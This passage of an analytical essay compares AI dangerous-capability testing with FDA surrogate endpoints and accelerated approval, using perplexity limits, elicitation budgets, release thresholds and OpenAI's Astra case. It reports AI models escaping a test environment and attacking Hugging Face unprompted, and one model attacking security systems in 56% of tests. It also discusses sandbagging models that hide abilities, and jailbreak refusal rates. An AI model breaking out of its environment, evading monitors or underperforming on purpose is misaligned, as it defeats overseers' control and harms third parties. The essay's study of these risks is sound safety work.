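The same generality makes it hard to choose a limit. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Without that knowledge, there is no equivalent of a surrogate threshold effect, and any limit is close to a guess.

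### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that a limit based on pretraining loss would have three drawbacks.

The loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, a model practises tasks such as coding problems and training reinforces whatever worked. To show how much this matters, Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

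| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Kaplan concludes that a low loss shows a model is at least fairly capable, but that a model with a high loss may be capable too. Later training weakens the link between loss and capability, much as later treatments weakened a similar link in colorectal cancer.

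Kaplan's second objection, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that a company could deliberately adjust its training to raise the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing it, so its perplexity is infinite on any test that includes a Z, even though it could still be brilliant at everything else.

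Differences between companies can distort the comparison even if nobody is cheating. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with negative log-probabilities that total 90 for each. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second is inside the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. This is easy to fix by dividing by the number of characters instead.

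Finally, Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

### What can be said for perplexity

Pachocki suggested limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan's figures are evidence against using perplexity alone, which isn't quite what OpenAI proposed. Kaplan also wants to track the loss, along with a general capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. They disagree mostly about how much weight to give the loss.

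A limit on perplexity might also slow progress considerably without stopping it. Ivanov studied 19 publicly downloadable models and predicted each one's capability score from its perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. If the same were true of the leading companies, holding perplexity fixed would slow progress to about 52% of its previous pace (95% confidence interval, 35% to 75%). Ivanov calls this slowdown the most a limit could achieve, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would work harder on everything else.

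Ivanov measured perplexity on web pages, code and other text, and the choice of text made little difference. This eases the concern that OpenAI's data, which come from a test made of code, exaggerate the progress of recent models because those models train more heavily on code.

Most alternatives to perplexity can also be gamed, so the objection about gaming is weaker than it looks. A company could, for example, lower a finished model's benchmark scores by putting less effort into elicitation. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, unless a company deliberately sabotages its result on a known dataset. Auditors inside the company could look for sabotage by training the model briefly on similar text and measuring the loss again. If the model had only been taught to avoid the letter Z, its loss would probably recover quickly, whereas a weak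 model's loss would stay high.

Kaplan's first objection is much harder to answer. The models in the table differ by up to 22 points at almost the same loss, so a developer can't use a high loss to rule out a dangerous ability. An unexpectedly low loss could still be a good reason to start testing sooner.

Some researchers would avoid measuring capability. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their computing power and cut the share they use to make models more capable, in one example from 66% to 20%. This limit would not go out of date as training became more efficient, though progress could still speed up within it. Companies would also have a reason to label capability research as something else, but Dean and Larsen argue that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

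### Early proxies and close proxies

The measures in this section and the last differ in how early a developer can obtain them and how far removed they are from actual harm.

| Proxy | When it is available | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | How efficiently the developer uses it |
| Perplexity | At the end of pretraining | Later training, and which abilities emerge |
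| Question benchmark | Soon after training | Whether the answers help anyone do the task |
| Exercise with experts | After days or weeks of work | Whether less skilled people could do the same |
| Uplift trial | After months, or more than a year | Access to materials, and the wish to cause harm |

Each proxy also has most of the gaps of those below it. Yu and colleagues describe how validity erodes along such chains, and note that halving a model's score for toxic language doesn't necessarily halve the harm it causes. Small losses add up quickly. Suppose compute predicts perplexity, perplexity predicts benchmark scores, and benchmark scores predict uplift, each with an R² of 0.8. If each relationship is linear and the errors are independent, compute predicts uplift with an R² of only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

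The closer measures are more convincing, but their results often come too late, as they did in the 2025 laboratory trial. A company that waited for such a trial before strengthening its safeguards would have to delay the release or leave the model under weaker safeguards for months.

Remote proxies are therefore most useful for decisions where a mistake does little harm, such as which models to test thoroughly. If a harmless model exceeds a compute threshold, the developer wastes some time on testing. Wrongly treating a model below the threshold as safe could be far more serious.

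Developers can also use the slower tests to correct the faster ones. Suppose a company chose a perplexity limit because models at that level scored about 150 on the capability index. At the rate Ivanov found, models at the same perplexity would score about 157 a year later. The company would need to tighten the limit every year to keep stopping models that score 150, and it would need new results from finished models to know by how much.

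## What a pass, a fail and an unclear result each justify

A drug moves closer to patients when it does well on a surrogate endpoint, but an AI model moves closer to release when it fails a test of dangerous capability. So the closest AI equivalent of prescribing drugs for extra heartbeats would be releasing a dangerous model because it had failed a test. Restricting a harmless model because it passed is more like the mistake researchers nearly made with gamma-interferon, a useful drug they considered judging by a measurement it didn't change.

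Two sources disagree about which result deserves more trust. The essay on Planned Obsolescence argues that a model that fails is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues almost the reverse, that a pass proves a model can do at least that much, while a fail is weak evidence that it can't.

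Both can be right, because the essay is about the step from ability to harm, whereas Barnett and Thiergart discuss the step from score to ability. A fail justifies release only if the model really couldn't do the task and an attacker would have needed the model to do it.

### The argument for ruling out a danger

A developer that releases a model because of its low scores is relying on four premises:

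1. The test covers the threat, so a model that could help cause the harm would also pass the test.
2. The testers' elicitation was good enough to bring out the model's ability.
3. The model did not underperform deliberately.
4. Nothing that people add later, such as better software tools, will supply the missing ability.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each is 90% likely and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 66%. If any premise is false, the low score is much less reassuring than it seems, though that doesn't make the model dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about gaps in testing generally, which create uncertainty but do not prove that a model has a hidden ability.

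The first premise is hard to check. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers who want to rule out misuse need to find every route to harm, while attackers need to find only one. A test of ability also doesn't measure whether the model will use that ability without being asked.

OpenAI ran into both problems in July 2026, when models it was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not monitored the model that escaped because, in Pachocki's account, it had underestimated what the model could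 do.

OpenAI used an informal version of the rule-out argument when it went without a particular safeguard because it thought the model wasn't capable enough to need it. The problem may not have been the tests, though. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that cyber benchmarks and expert assessments had already led Epoch AI to expect that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack. If so, better tests would have helped only if OpenAI had also drawn the right conclusion from them.

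### How much effort the testers made

The best recent evidence on elicitation comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On the five in the main experiment, a model could use 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as in a typical published test, summarise its earlier work when it ran out of memory, and submit up to 999 answers. The researchers deliberately kept these methods simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the same models.

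In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed one of AISI's cyber exercises, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI also estimated the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

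A developer that used the smaller budget would have underestimated those models by a factor of seven. It would also have missed the most important abilities, because longer tasks need more tokens and a fixed budget cuts those tasks off first. Newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones, so a limit adequate for last year's model may be too low for this year's.

Extra tokens didn't help on a set of difficult medical questions, where every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that more computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. So a fail on a cyber exercise with a small token budget is weak evidence that the model can't do the task, but the budget may matter less on written biology questions.

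A developer can detect this problem by checking whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. If it was, the score is only a minimum for the model's ability, and the developer should treat the result as unclear. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so there was no obvious place to stop.

One answer is that testers can stop once their elicitation matches what an attacker could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework in which a developer promises to match its elicitation to the resources of the people in its threat model. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a hostile government. Testers have some advantages, such as access to versions of a model without safety training, but they lose them if somebody steals the model's weights,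 the numbers that make up the trained model.

### Models that fail on purpose

A fail is worthless if the model recognised the test and hid its ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) suggests that basic monitoring would probably catch current models doing this, but warns that this monitoring is fragile. The third premise is therefore fairly safe for many of today's models, but likely to become less so.

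One way to check whether a low score is deliberate comes from psychologists who test whether patients are exaggerating their symptoms. On 100 questions with four answer choices each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right by guessing. A score of 10 is very unlikely by chance, so a person who gets it probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

Unfortunately, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small language models told to underperform tended to favour answers in particular positions rather than avoid the right answers in this way. A model that always picks the second option will score about 25% if the right answers are spread evenly across four positions, which looks like ignorance.

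Another approach is to train the model briefly on the dangerous task and see whether its score jumps. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work when people already have examples of correct answers, such as known security flaws. It can't work for attacks that no human has discovered, because there is nothing to train on.

### Abilities that arrive after the test

The fourth premise can be false even if the test was perfect when it was run. In one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of memory error. Barnett and Thiergart report that when researchers gave the same model a better set of tools, called Project Naptime, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

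Falling prices have a similar effect. A budget of 50 million tokens per task may be too expensive for most attackers when a model is released but easily affordable two years later. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can test it again and add safeguards, so the premise only has to hold until the next test. But the developer needs to schedule that test, because a fail becomes less informative over time.

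### How likely a danger has to be

A developer can't be certain of all four premises, so it has to decide how much doubt to accept. That depends on how burdensome the safeguards are and what harm they would prevent.

Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, and C the cost of the safeguards. L is the expected loss from releasing a model with the capability but without the safeguards, including the chance that nobody misuses it. The safeguards would prevent a share r of that loss.

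Expected loss without safeguards = p × L
Expected loss with safeguards = C + p × (1 − r) × L

Safeguards are worth having when the second figure is lower, which happens when:

p > C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose the safeguards cost 1, the loss would be 100, and the safeguards would prevent half of that loss. The developer should respond if the chance that the model has the capability is more than 1 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 2%.

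Now suppose that before the test, the developer thinks there is a 20% chance. The test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that 90% of capable models pass it, and a specificity of 70%, meaning that 70% of models without the capability fail it. Among 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capability | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Does not have it | 240 | 560 | 800 |
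| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

After a pass, the probability that the model is dangerous is 180 ÷ 420, or 43%, so more than half of the models that pass are harmless. After a fail, it is 20 ÷ 580, or 3.4%. That is much lower than the 20% before the test but still above the 2% bar, so the developer should add the safeguards even though the model failed.

Weak elicitation makes a fail much less reassuring. If the testers used too small a budget and sensitivity fell to 60%, then 80 capable models would fail along with the 560 harmless ones. A model that failed would then have a 12.5% chance (80 ÷ 640) of being capable, more than six times the 2% bar. To get below that bar, the test would need a sensitivity of about 94%.

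A second test would help if it were likely to catch the models that the first one missed. With an independent test of the same quality, only 2 of the 20 missed models would fail again, and the probability that a model has the capability after two fails would be about 0.5%. But if both tests had the same low token limit, all 20 might fail both, and the second result would then provide no reassurance.

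These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the sensitivity of a real test of dangerous capability. The loss is even harder to estimate. If it were 10 instead of 100, the bar would be 20%, and the probability after a fail would be well below it. So two people can accept the same test result but disagree about the release because they differ on how bad an attack would be. They may also disagree about specificity. If benchmarks exaggerate the danger, as the 2025 laboratory trial suggests some do, more harmless models will pass and a pass will be weaker evidence of danger. With a specificity of 40%, the probability after a pass would fall from 43% to 27%, still far above the 2% bar.

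### Margins and early warnings

A developer can allow for some of these errors by setting its cut-off below the level it considers dangerous. It needs one margin for ability that its tests miss and another for progress that models make before the next test.

Suppose a developer thinks a model becomes dangerous when it can complete cyber tasks that take an expert 70 hours. If models' ability doubles between one round of testing and the next, the developer should respond at 35 hours. If its tests also understate ability by a factor of seven, as AISI's did with a smaller budget, it should respond when the measured figure reaches 5 hours. Better elicitation would let the developer raise this cut-off towards 35 hours, which gives it a commercial reason to test thoroughly.

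Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a way to calculate the first margin. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale and assume that a model always fails tests above its real level. It may fail some below that level too. If the tests are equally sensitive all along the scale, their model gives:

Chance of missing that a model has passed a given level = e^(−k × d)

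Here d is how far the model has gone past the danger level, and k measures how sensitive the tests are. When a model has only just reached the danger level, d is zero and the tests will miss it. A cut-off set at that level will therefore always give a late warning.

If k is 2 and the cut-off is half a unit below the danger level, there is a 37% chance that an AI model will reach the danger level without setting off the warning. With a margin of 1.5 units, the chance falls to 5%. Tests twice as sensitive would need only half that margin for the same 5% chance. Real dangers don't fall on a single scale, and k is unknown, so this calculation is more useful for comparing testing plans than for choosing a cut-off.

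Early warnings usually depend on a simpler skill, which Barnett and Thiergart call a precursor, appearing some time before the dangerous one. If the dangerous ability follows before the next test, or if both appear together, the developer will get no warning, and no formula for the margin will fix this. A new elicitation method could reveal both abilities at once. The jump from 5% to 71% with Project Naptime would have crossed most margins a developer might have chosen.

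### What false alarms cost

One objection is that such a low bar makes testing pointless. In the example, the developer should add safeguards whether the model passes, fails or is never tested. It would then restrict all 1,000 models, although 800 are harmless. Staff may also stop taking warnings seriously if every new model triggers one.

The Hugging Face incident illustrates how restrictions can hinder defenders. The security firm ThreatDown writes that when Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with a commercial AI model, its safeguards blocked them because it could not distinguish defenders from attackers. They had to switch to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and run it on their own computers. OpenAI argues that AI currently gives defenders a temporary chance to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. If that's right, restricting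 a model for six months could do more damage now than it would later.

A safety response can also delay research. OpenAI said in August that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that much of the training and testing of Astra was still on hold. It was moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first, so the interrupted work included some meant to make models safer. The new monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors.

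The formula can include these costs. Suppose the safeguards still cost the developer 1, but also do 10 worth of damage by hindering defenders. C is now 11, and the bar rises from 2% to 22%. A fail no longer justifies the safeguards, even with weak elicitation. A pass still does, at 43%, so the test result again affects the decision.

But the developer can often reduce the harm to defenders without giving up the safeguards. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme after the incident. If such exemptions cut the damage to defenders from 10 to 2, C would be 3 and the bar would be 6%. At that bar, a fail would clear the model if the test was good, but not if elicitation was weak.

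### Matching the response to the evidence

A low bar is much easier to defend if the first response is a mild one. The developer can then save the expensive responses for stronger evidence. To find the bar for each step, it divides the extra cost of that step by the extra loss the step would prevent. With a possible loss of 100, the steps might look like this:

| Response | Extra cost | Extra share of loss prevented | Bar |
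|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, with exemptions for trusted defenders | 3 | 50% | 6% |
| Dangerous functions for approved users only | 10 | 40% | 25% |
| No release | 8 | 10% | 80% |

A fail on the good test leaves a probability of 3.4%, so the developer could release the model without any of these measures. A fail after weak elicitation (12.5%) would justify the filters. A pass (43%) would justify limiting the dangerous functions as well, but the developer would need much stronger evidence before withholding the model. The Planned Obsolescence essay similarly argues that decision-makers will accept costly measures only after a test hard and realistic enough to convince them.

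In this example, an unclear result justifies using the filters. If a test breaks down and provides no information, the probability that the model is dangerous stays at the original 20%, far above 6%. Treating that result as a fail would mean releasing the model without safeguards despite that risk. If the result is unclear because the model solved every task and the testers ran out of harder ones, the probability should be higher than 20%. OpenAI acted on this principle when it tightened its controls because it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra.

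Companies already vary the strength of their responses to some extent. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have released models to selected partners first and slowed some releases. In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller runs continued. It later planned to make Astra generally available but limit access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

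OpenAI's new monitoring system requires even less evidence to trigger a much smaller response. When it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An unclear result is therefore enough to justify a pause, which is sensible because a short pause does little harm and staff can easily reverse it.

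A company that publishes a model's weights can't limit dangerous functions to approved users, stop people from removing the model's filters, or withdraw the model if someone later builds tools that supply an ability it lacked. So before publishing, the company needs evidence that the model will remain safe with tools that don't yet exist, and no test can provide that directly.

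## Acting on a proxy first and confirming it later

An unclear test result can justify restricting an AI model before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. Somebody then has to find out whether it is. Otherwise, the restriction may stay long after it is useful, or end when it becomes inconvenient. US drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem since 1992, when they began letting companies sell some drugs on incomplete evidence if they promised to gather the rest later.

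### How accelerated approval works

The FDA created accelerated approval at the height of the HIV epidemic. According to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025), the FDA official Robert Temple had earlier distinguished "validated" surrogates, which could support full approval, from "reasonably likely" ones, which could support provisional use. Accelerated approval relies on the second kind, and the company sells the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial.

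If that trial finds a benefit, the FDA converts the provisional approval to a traditional one. If the trial fails, or the company never completes it, the FDA can withdraw the approval. The FDA makes these decisions separately for each use of a drug. Bevacizumab, for example, lost its approval for breast cancer after later trials found no effect on survival, but doctors still use it for other cancers.

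### Late trials and unconfirmed drugs

The inspector general of the US health department reviewed the accelerated approval programme in 2022. Of the 278 approvals granted by the end of 2021, 104 still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and about a third of those had a trial past its original completion date. One trial was almost 12 years late. Between 2018 and 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

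In 2024, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff published an analysis of 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). Yet the FDA had converted 29 to traditional approval, so it converted at least nine without evidence of either benefit. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn ten more, and seven were still unresolved.

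Some of the other 26 may still help patients. In many cancer trials, patients in the comparison group can switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse, which makes any difference in survival harder to detect. But the FDA often accepted another surrogate, such as the time until the cancer grew, as confirmation of the first. A drug can therefore complete the process without anyone showing that it helps people live longer or feel better.

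A company with an approved drug has little reason to hurry the trial meant to confirm its benefit. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the trial might show the surrogate didn't predict a benefit. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, because it slightly increased a muscle protein. The agency's scientific staff and an outside committee had advised against approval. The FDA later approved three similar drugs based on the same surrogate, and when the Federation reviewed them, no completed study had confirmed a benefit from any of the four.

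Approval can also make the trial harder to run. Patients who can get a drug from their doctor are often unwilling to join a study in which they might receive a placebo.

### Makena, aducanumab and voxelotor

Makena was an injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA approved it in 2011 because 37% of women taking it in a trial gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The timing of birth was a surrogate for the baby's health. The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women, most of them in Russia and Ukraine, partly because American doctors were already prescribing the drug.

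The results came out in 2019. About 23% of women on Makena and 22% on placebo gave birth before 37 weeks, and roughly 5% of babies in each group died or had serious complications. So the trial showed no benefit to babies, and it did not reproduce the first trial's effect on preterm birth, the surrogate. Its participants were at lower risk than those in the first trial, which may explain some of the difference, but the first result may also have been partly luck. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, the manufacturer asked for a hearing, and the drug stayed on the market for four years after the results, until April 2023.

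The FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, in 2021 because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The agency's own statisticians had found no association between the drug's effect on amyloid and its effect on patients' symptoms. Three members of the FDA's advisory committee resigned after the approval. The agency gave the manufacturer, Biogen, about nine years to confirm a benefit, but Biogen dropped the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial before it produced a result.

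Medicare did more than the FDA to limit the damage. Aducanumab had a list price of $56,000 a year, and Medicare would pay for it only for patients in an approved trial, which gave the manufacturer a commercial reason to run one. Amyloid removal turned out to be a better surrogate than aducanumab's critics expected. Lecanemab, a later drug that removes amyloid, slowed patients' decline in a large trial, though only by about half a point on an 18-point scale.

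In the third case, the trials after approval may have uncovered serious harm. People with sickle cell disease have too little haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The FDA approved voxelotor in 2019 after haemoglobin rose by more than one gram per decilitre in 51% of patients taking it and 7% of those on placebo. Some doctors doubted this surrogate because voxelotor makes haemoglobin hold on to oxygen more tightly, so a patient's haemoglobin could rise without more oxygen reaching the rest of the body.

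In a later trial of 236 children at raised risk of stroke, eight died on voxelotor and two on placebo. That trial also used a surrogate, the speed of blood flow in the brain, so it was not designed to detect a difference in deaths. The difference was visible only because the trial had a placebo group, and the deaths were too few to establish how dangerous the drug was. Pfizer, which had bought the drug's developer, withdrew voxelotor worldwide in September 2024, after patients had been taking it for almost five years.

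### The 2022 reform and the case for the programme

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must now report on the trial's progress every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. These changes address the delays in the Makena case fairly directly. Researchers do not yet know how well they work, because most of the published evidence concerns drugs approved earlier.

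The reform does less to address weak surrogates. In December 2025 the FDA formally qualified bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials, after a project that began in 2013 and relied on existing data. The Institute for Progress complains that new surrogates face this kind of scrutiny while old ones stay in use because the FDA once accepted them.

Even so, there is a good case for accelerated approval. In 2001 the FDA approved imatinib for chronic myeloid leukaemia because the drug returned many patients' blood counts to normal. This blood cancer had usually killed patients within several years. In the trial that later confirmed the drug's benefit, more than 80% of patients who started on imatinib were alive after ten years. Patients in 2001, like the first AIDS patients, could not wait for that result.

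Faster approval may also lead companies to develop more drugs. The Institute for Progress describes a 2015 study that estimated that getting a drug to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7% to 23%. Blood cancers, where most approvals rest on quick surrogates, attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. However, a quick but weak surrogate would attract money for the same reason, so this is an argument for surrogates that are good as well as quick.

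### Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4

An AI developer can use the same idea in reverse by restricting a model first and then checking whether the restriction was necessary. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It released the model with filters and security measures called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and left open the possibility of relaxing them if further work showed that the model was below the threshold.

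Nine months later, Hong and colleagues published a laboratory study that was the nearest thing to a confirmatory trial. It found no significant benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025, which is some evidence that the precaution was unnecessary. But the study was too small to settle the matter, and by then Anthropic had released stronger models under the same protections, so whether Opus 4 had needed them no longer mattered much in practice.

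### How OpenAI tested Astra

OpenAI's decision about Astra went further, because the company got a firmer answer in time to act on it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

OpenAI's framework gives two ways for a model to reach Critical. The model might find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. Or it might devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

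OpenAI acted without waiting to find out whether Astra met either condition. It paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. Other work continued while monitors checked the model's reasoning and actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on its own model over cyber concerns.

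Better evidence came over the next 25 days. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. All 20 had become public between June and August 2026.

Astra did far better on the new set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and produced much less text. During the test it also found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about. Contamination is unlikely to explain this, since a model can't easily have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported.

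OpenAI also had experts test Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. The company had also begun rewriting the framework in the weeks before.

The definition still left room for judgment. It refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described successful attacks on only a few pieces of software. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, also found a large but limited improvement. On tests against real software and hardware, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. These results are consistent with OpenAI's rating, because the framework doesn't require a model to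 succeed at the hardest attacks experts can devise, but they suggest that a stricter definition of Critical could have led to a different rating.

### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. By then OpenAI had concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to satisfy the framework.

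One of those safeguards was training the model to refuse harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Other monitors checked for unauthorised actions by the model itself and could stop a task automatically.

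OpenAI tested this second danger with exercises based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the exercises around an incident it already understood, and a model might behave differently in a new situation.

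The release resembled accelerated approval more than the August pause did. OpenAI released the product because it had done well on early measures, such as refusal rate, that were surrogates for preventing real cyberattacks. If each attempt to trick Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences that might catch a persistent attacker. But the example shows why a high refusal rate doesn't establish how much harm the safeguards prevent.

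### The UK test in December

On 1 December, the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network built to be its hardest cyber test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network, unlike the institute's earlier one, had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra compromised it in all 11 attempts that finished, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

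According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the newer model took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, while the older one took 42.6 hours and $429. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both. The results were particularly useful because they concerned the second part of OpenAI's definition, which is carrying out an attack from start to finish with only a general goal. Most of the evidence OpenAI had described in September concerned finding and exploiting individual flaws.

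The network tested in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) had automated defences but no security staff to watch for intruders and respond. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, as if they already had a foothold in the network. The test therefore provides weaker evidence about whether the models can break in than about what they can do once inside, and AISI plans to test the two separately.

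Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on this network. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, just as a large trial in one hospital may not predict results elsewhere. But AISI regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows that the test was not trivially easy.

AISI also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, which was the right way to measure ability. But the test therefore confirmed OpenAI's reason for restricting Astra, not its reason for releasing it. Confirming the reason for release would require leaving the safeguards on and having skilled outsiders try to get around them. It would also require evidence from actual use, such as how many people had obtained dangerous help and how quickly OpenAI had noticed.

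### What should lift a provisional safeguard

A developer might lift a restriction because the danger turned out not to exist, or because it had found a better way to control the danger. OpenAI lifted one for the second reason on 28 August, when it restarted a large training run it had paused. It was about to conclude that Astra had reached Critical, but its new security requirements were in place. That is a reasonable basis for resuming work, but OpenAI both wrote the requirements and judged whether it had met them.

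One good result is not enough evidence to lift a restriction on the grounds that the danger is absent. In the last section's invented example, a model that passed the first test had a 43% chance of having the dangerous ability. If it then fails a second, independent test of the same quality, that chance falls to 9.7%. Of the 180 capable models that passed the first test, 18 would fail the second, as would 168 of the 240 harmless ones, so 18 of the 186 that failed it would have the ability.

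That is below the 25% bar for limiting dangerous functions to approved users, but above the 6% bar for filters. The developer could therefore open the functions to all users and keep the filters. If the model failed another independent test, the probability would fall to about 1.5%, and the developer could remove the filters too. Restrictions can be lifted in steps, just as they were imposed, starting with the most burdensome.

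The developer should have to produce this evidence, and the restriction should stay until it does. If the restriction instead expired unless somebody confirmed the danger, a developer could get it lifted by not testing the model. Makena shows how much the default matters. The drug stayed on sale while the FDA worked to remove it, even though its benefit had failed to appear.

One objection is that a "provisional" safeguard would become permanent, because no developer can prove that a powerful model is harmless. Exemptions for trusted users partly address this. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions. To justify such an exemption, the developer has to show only that a particular group can use the model safely, which is easier than showing that anyone can.

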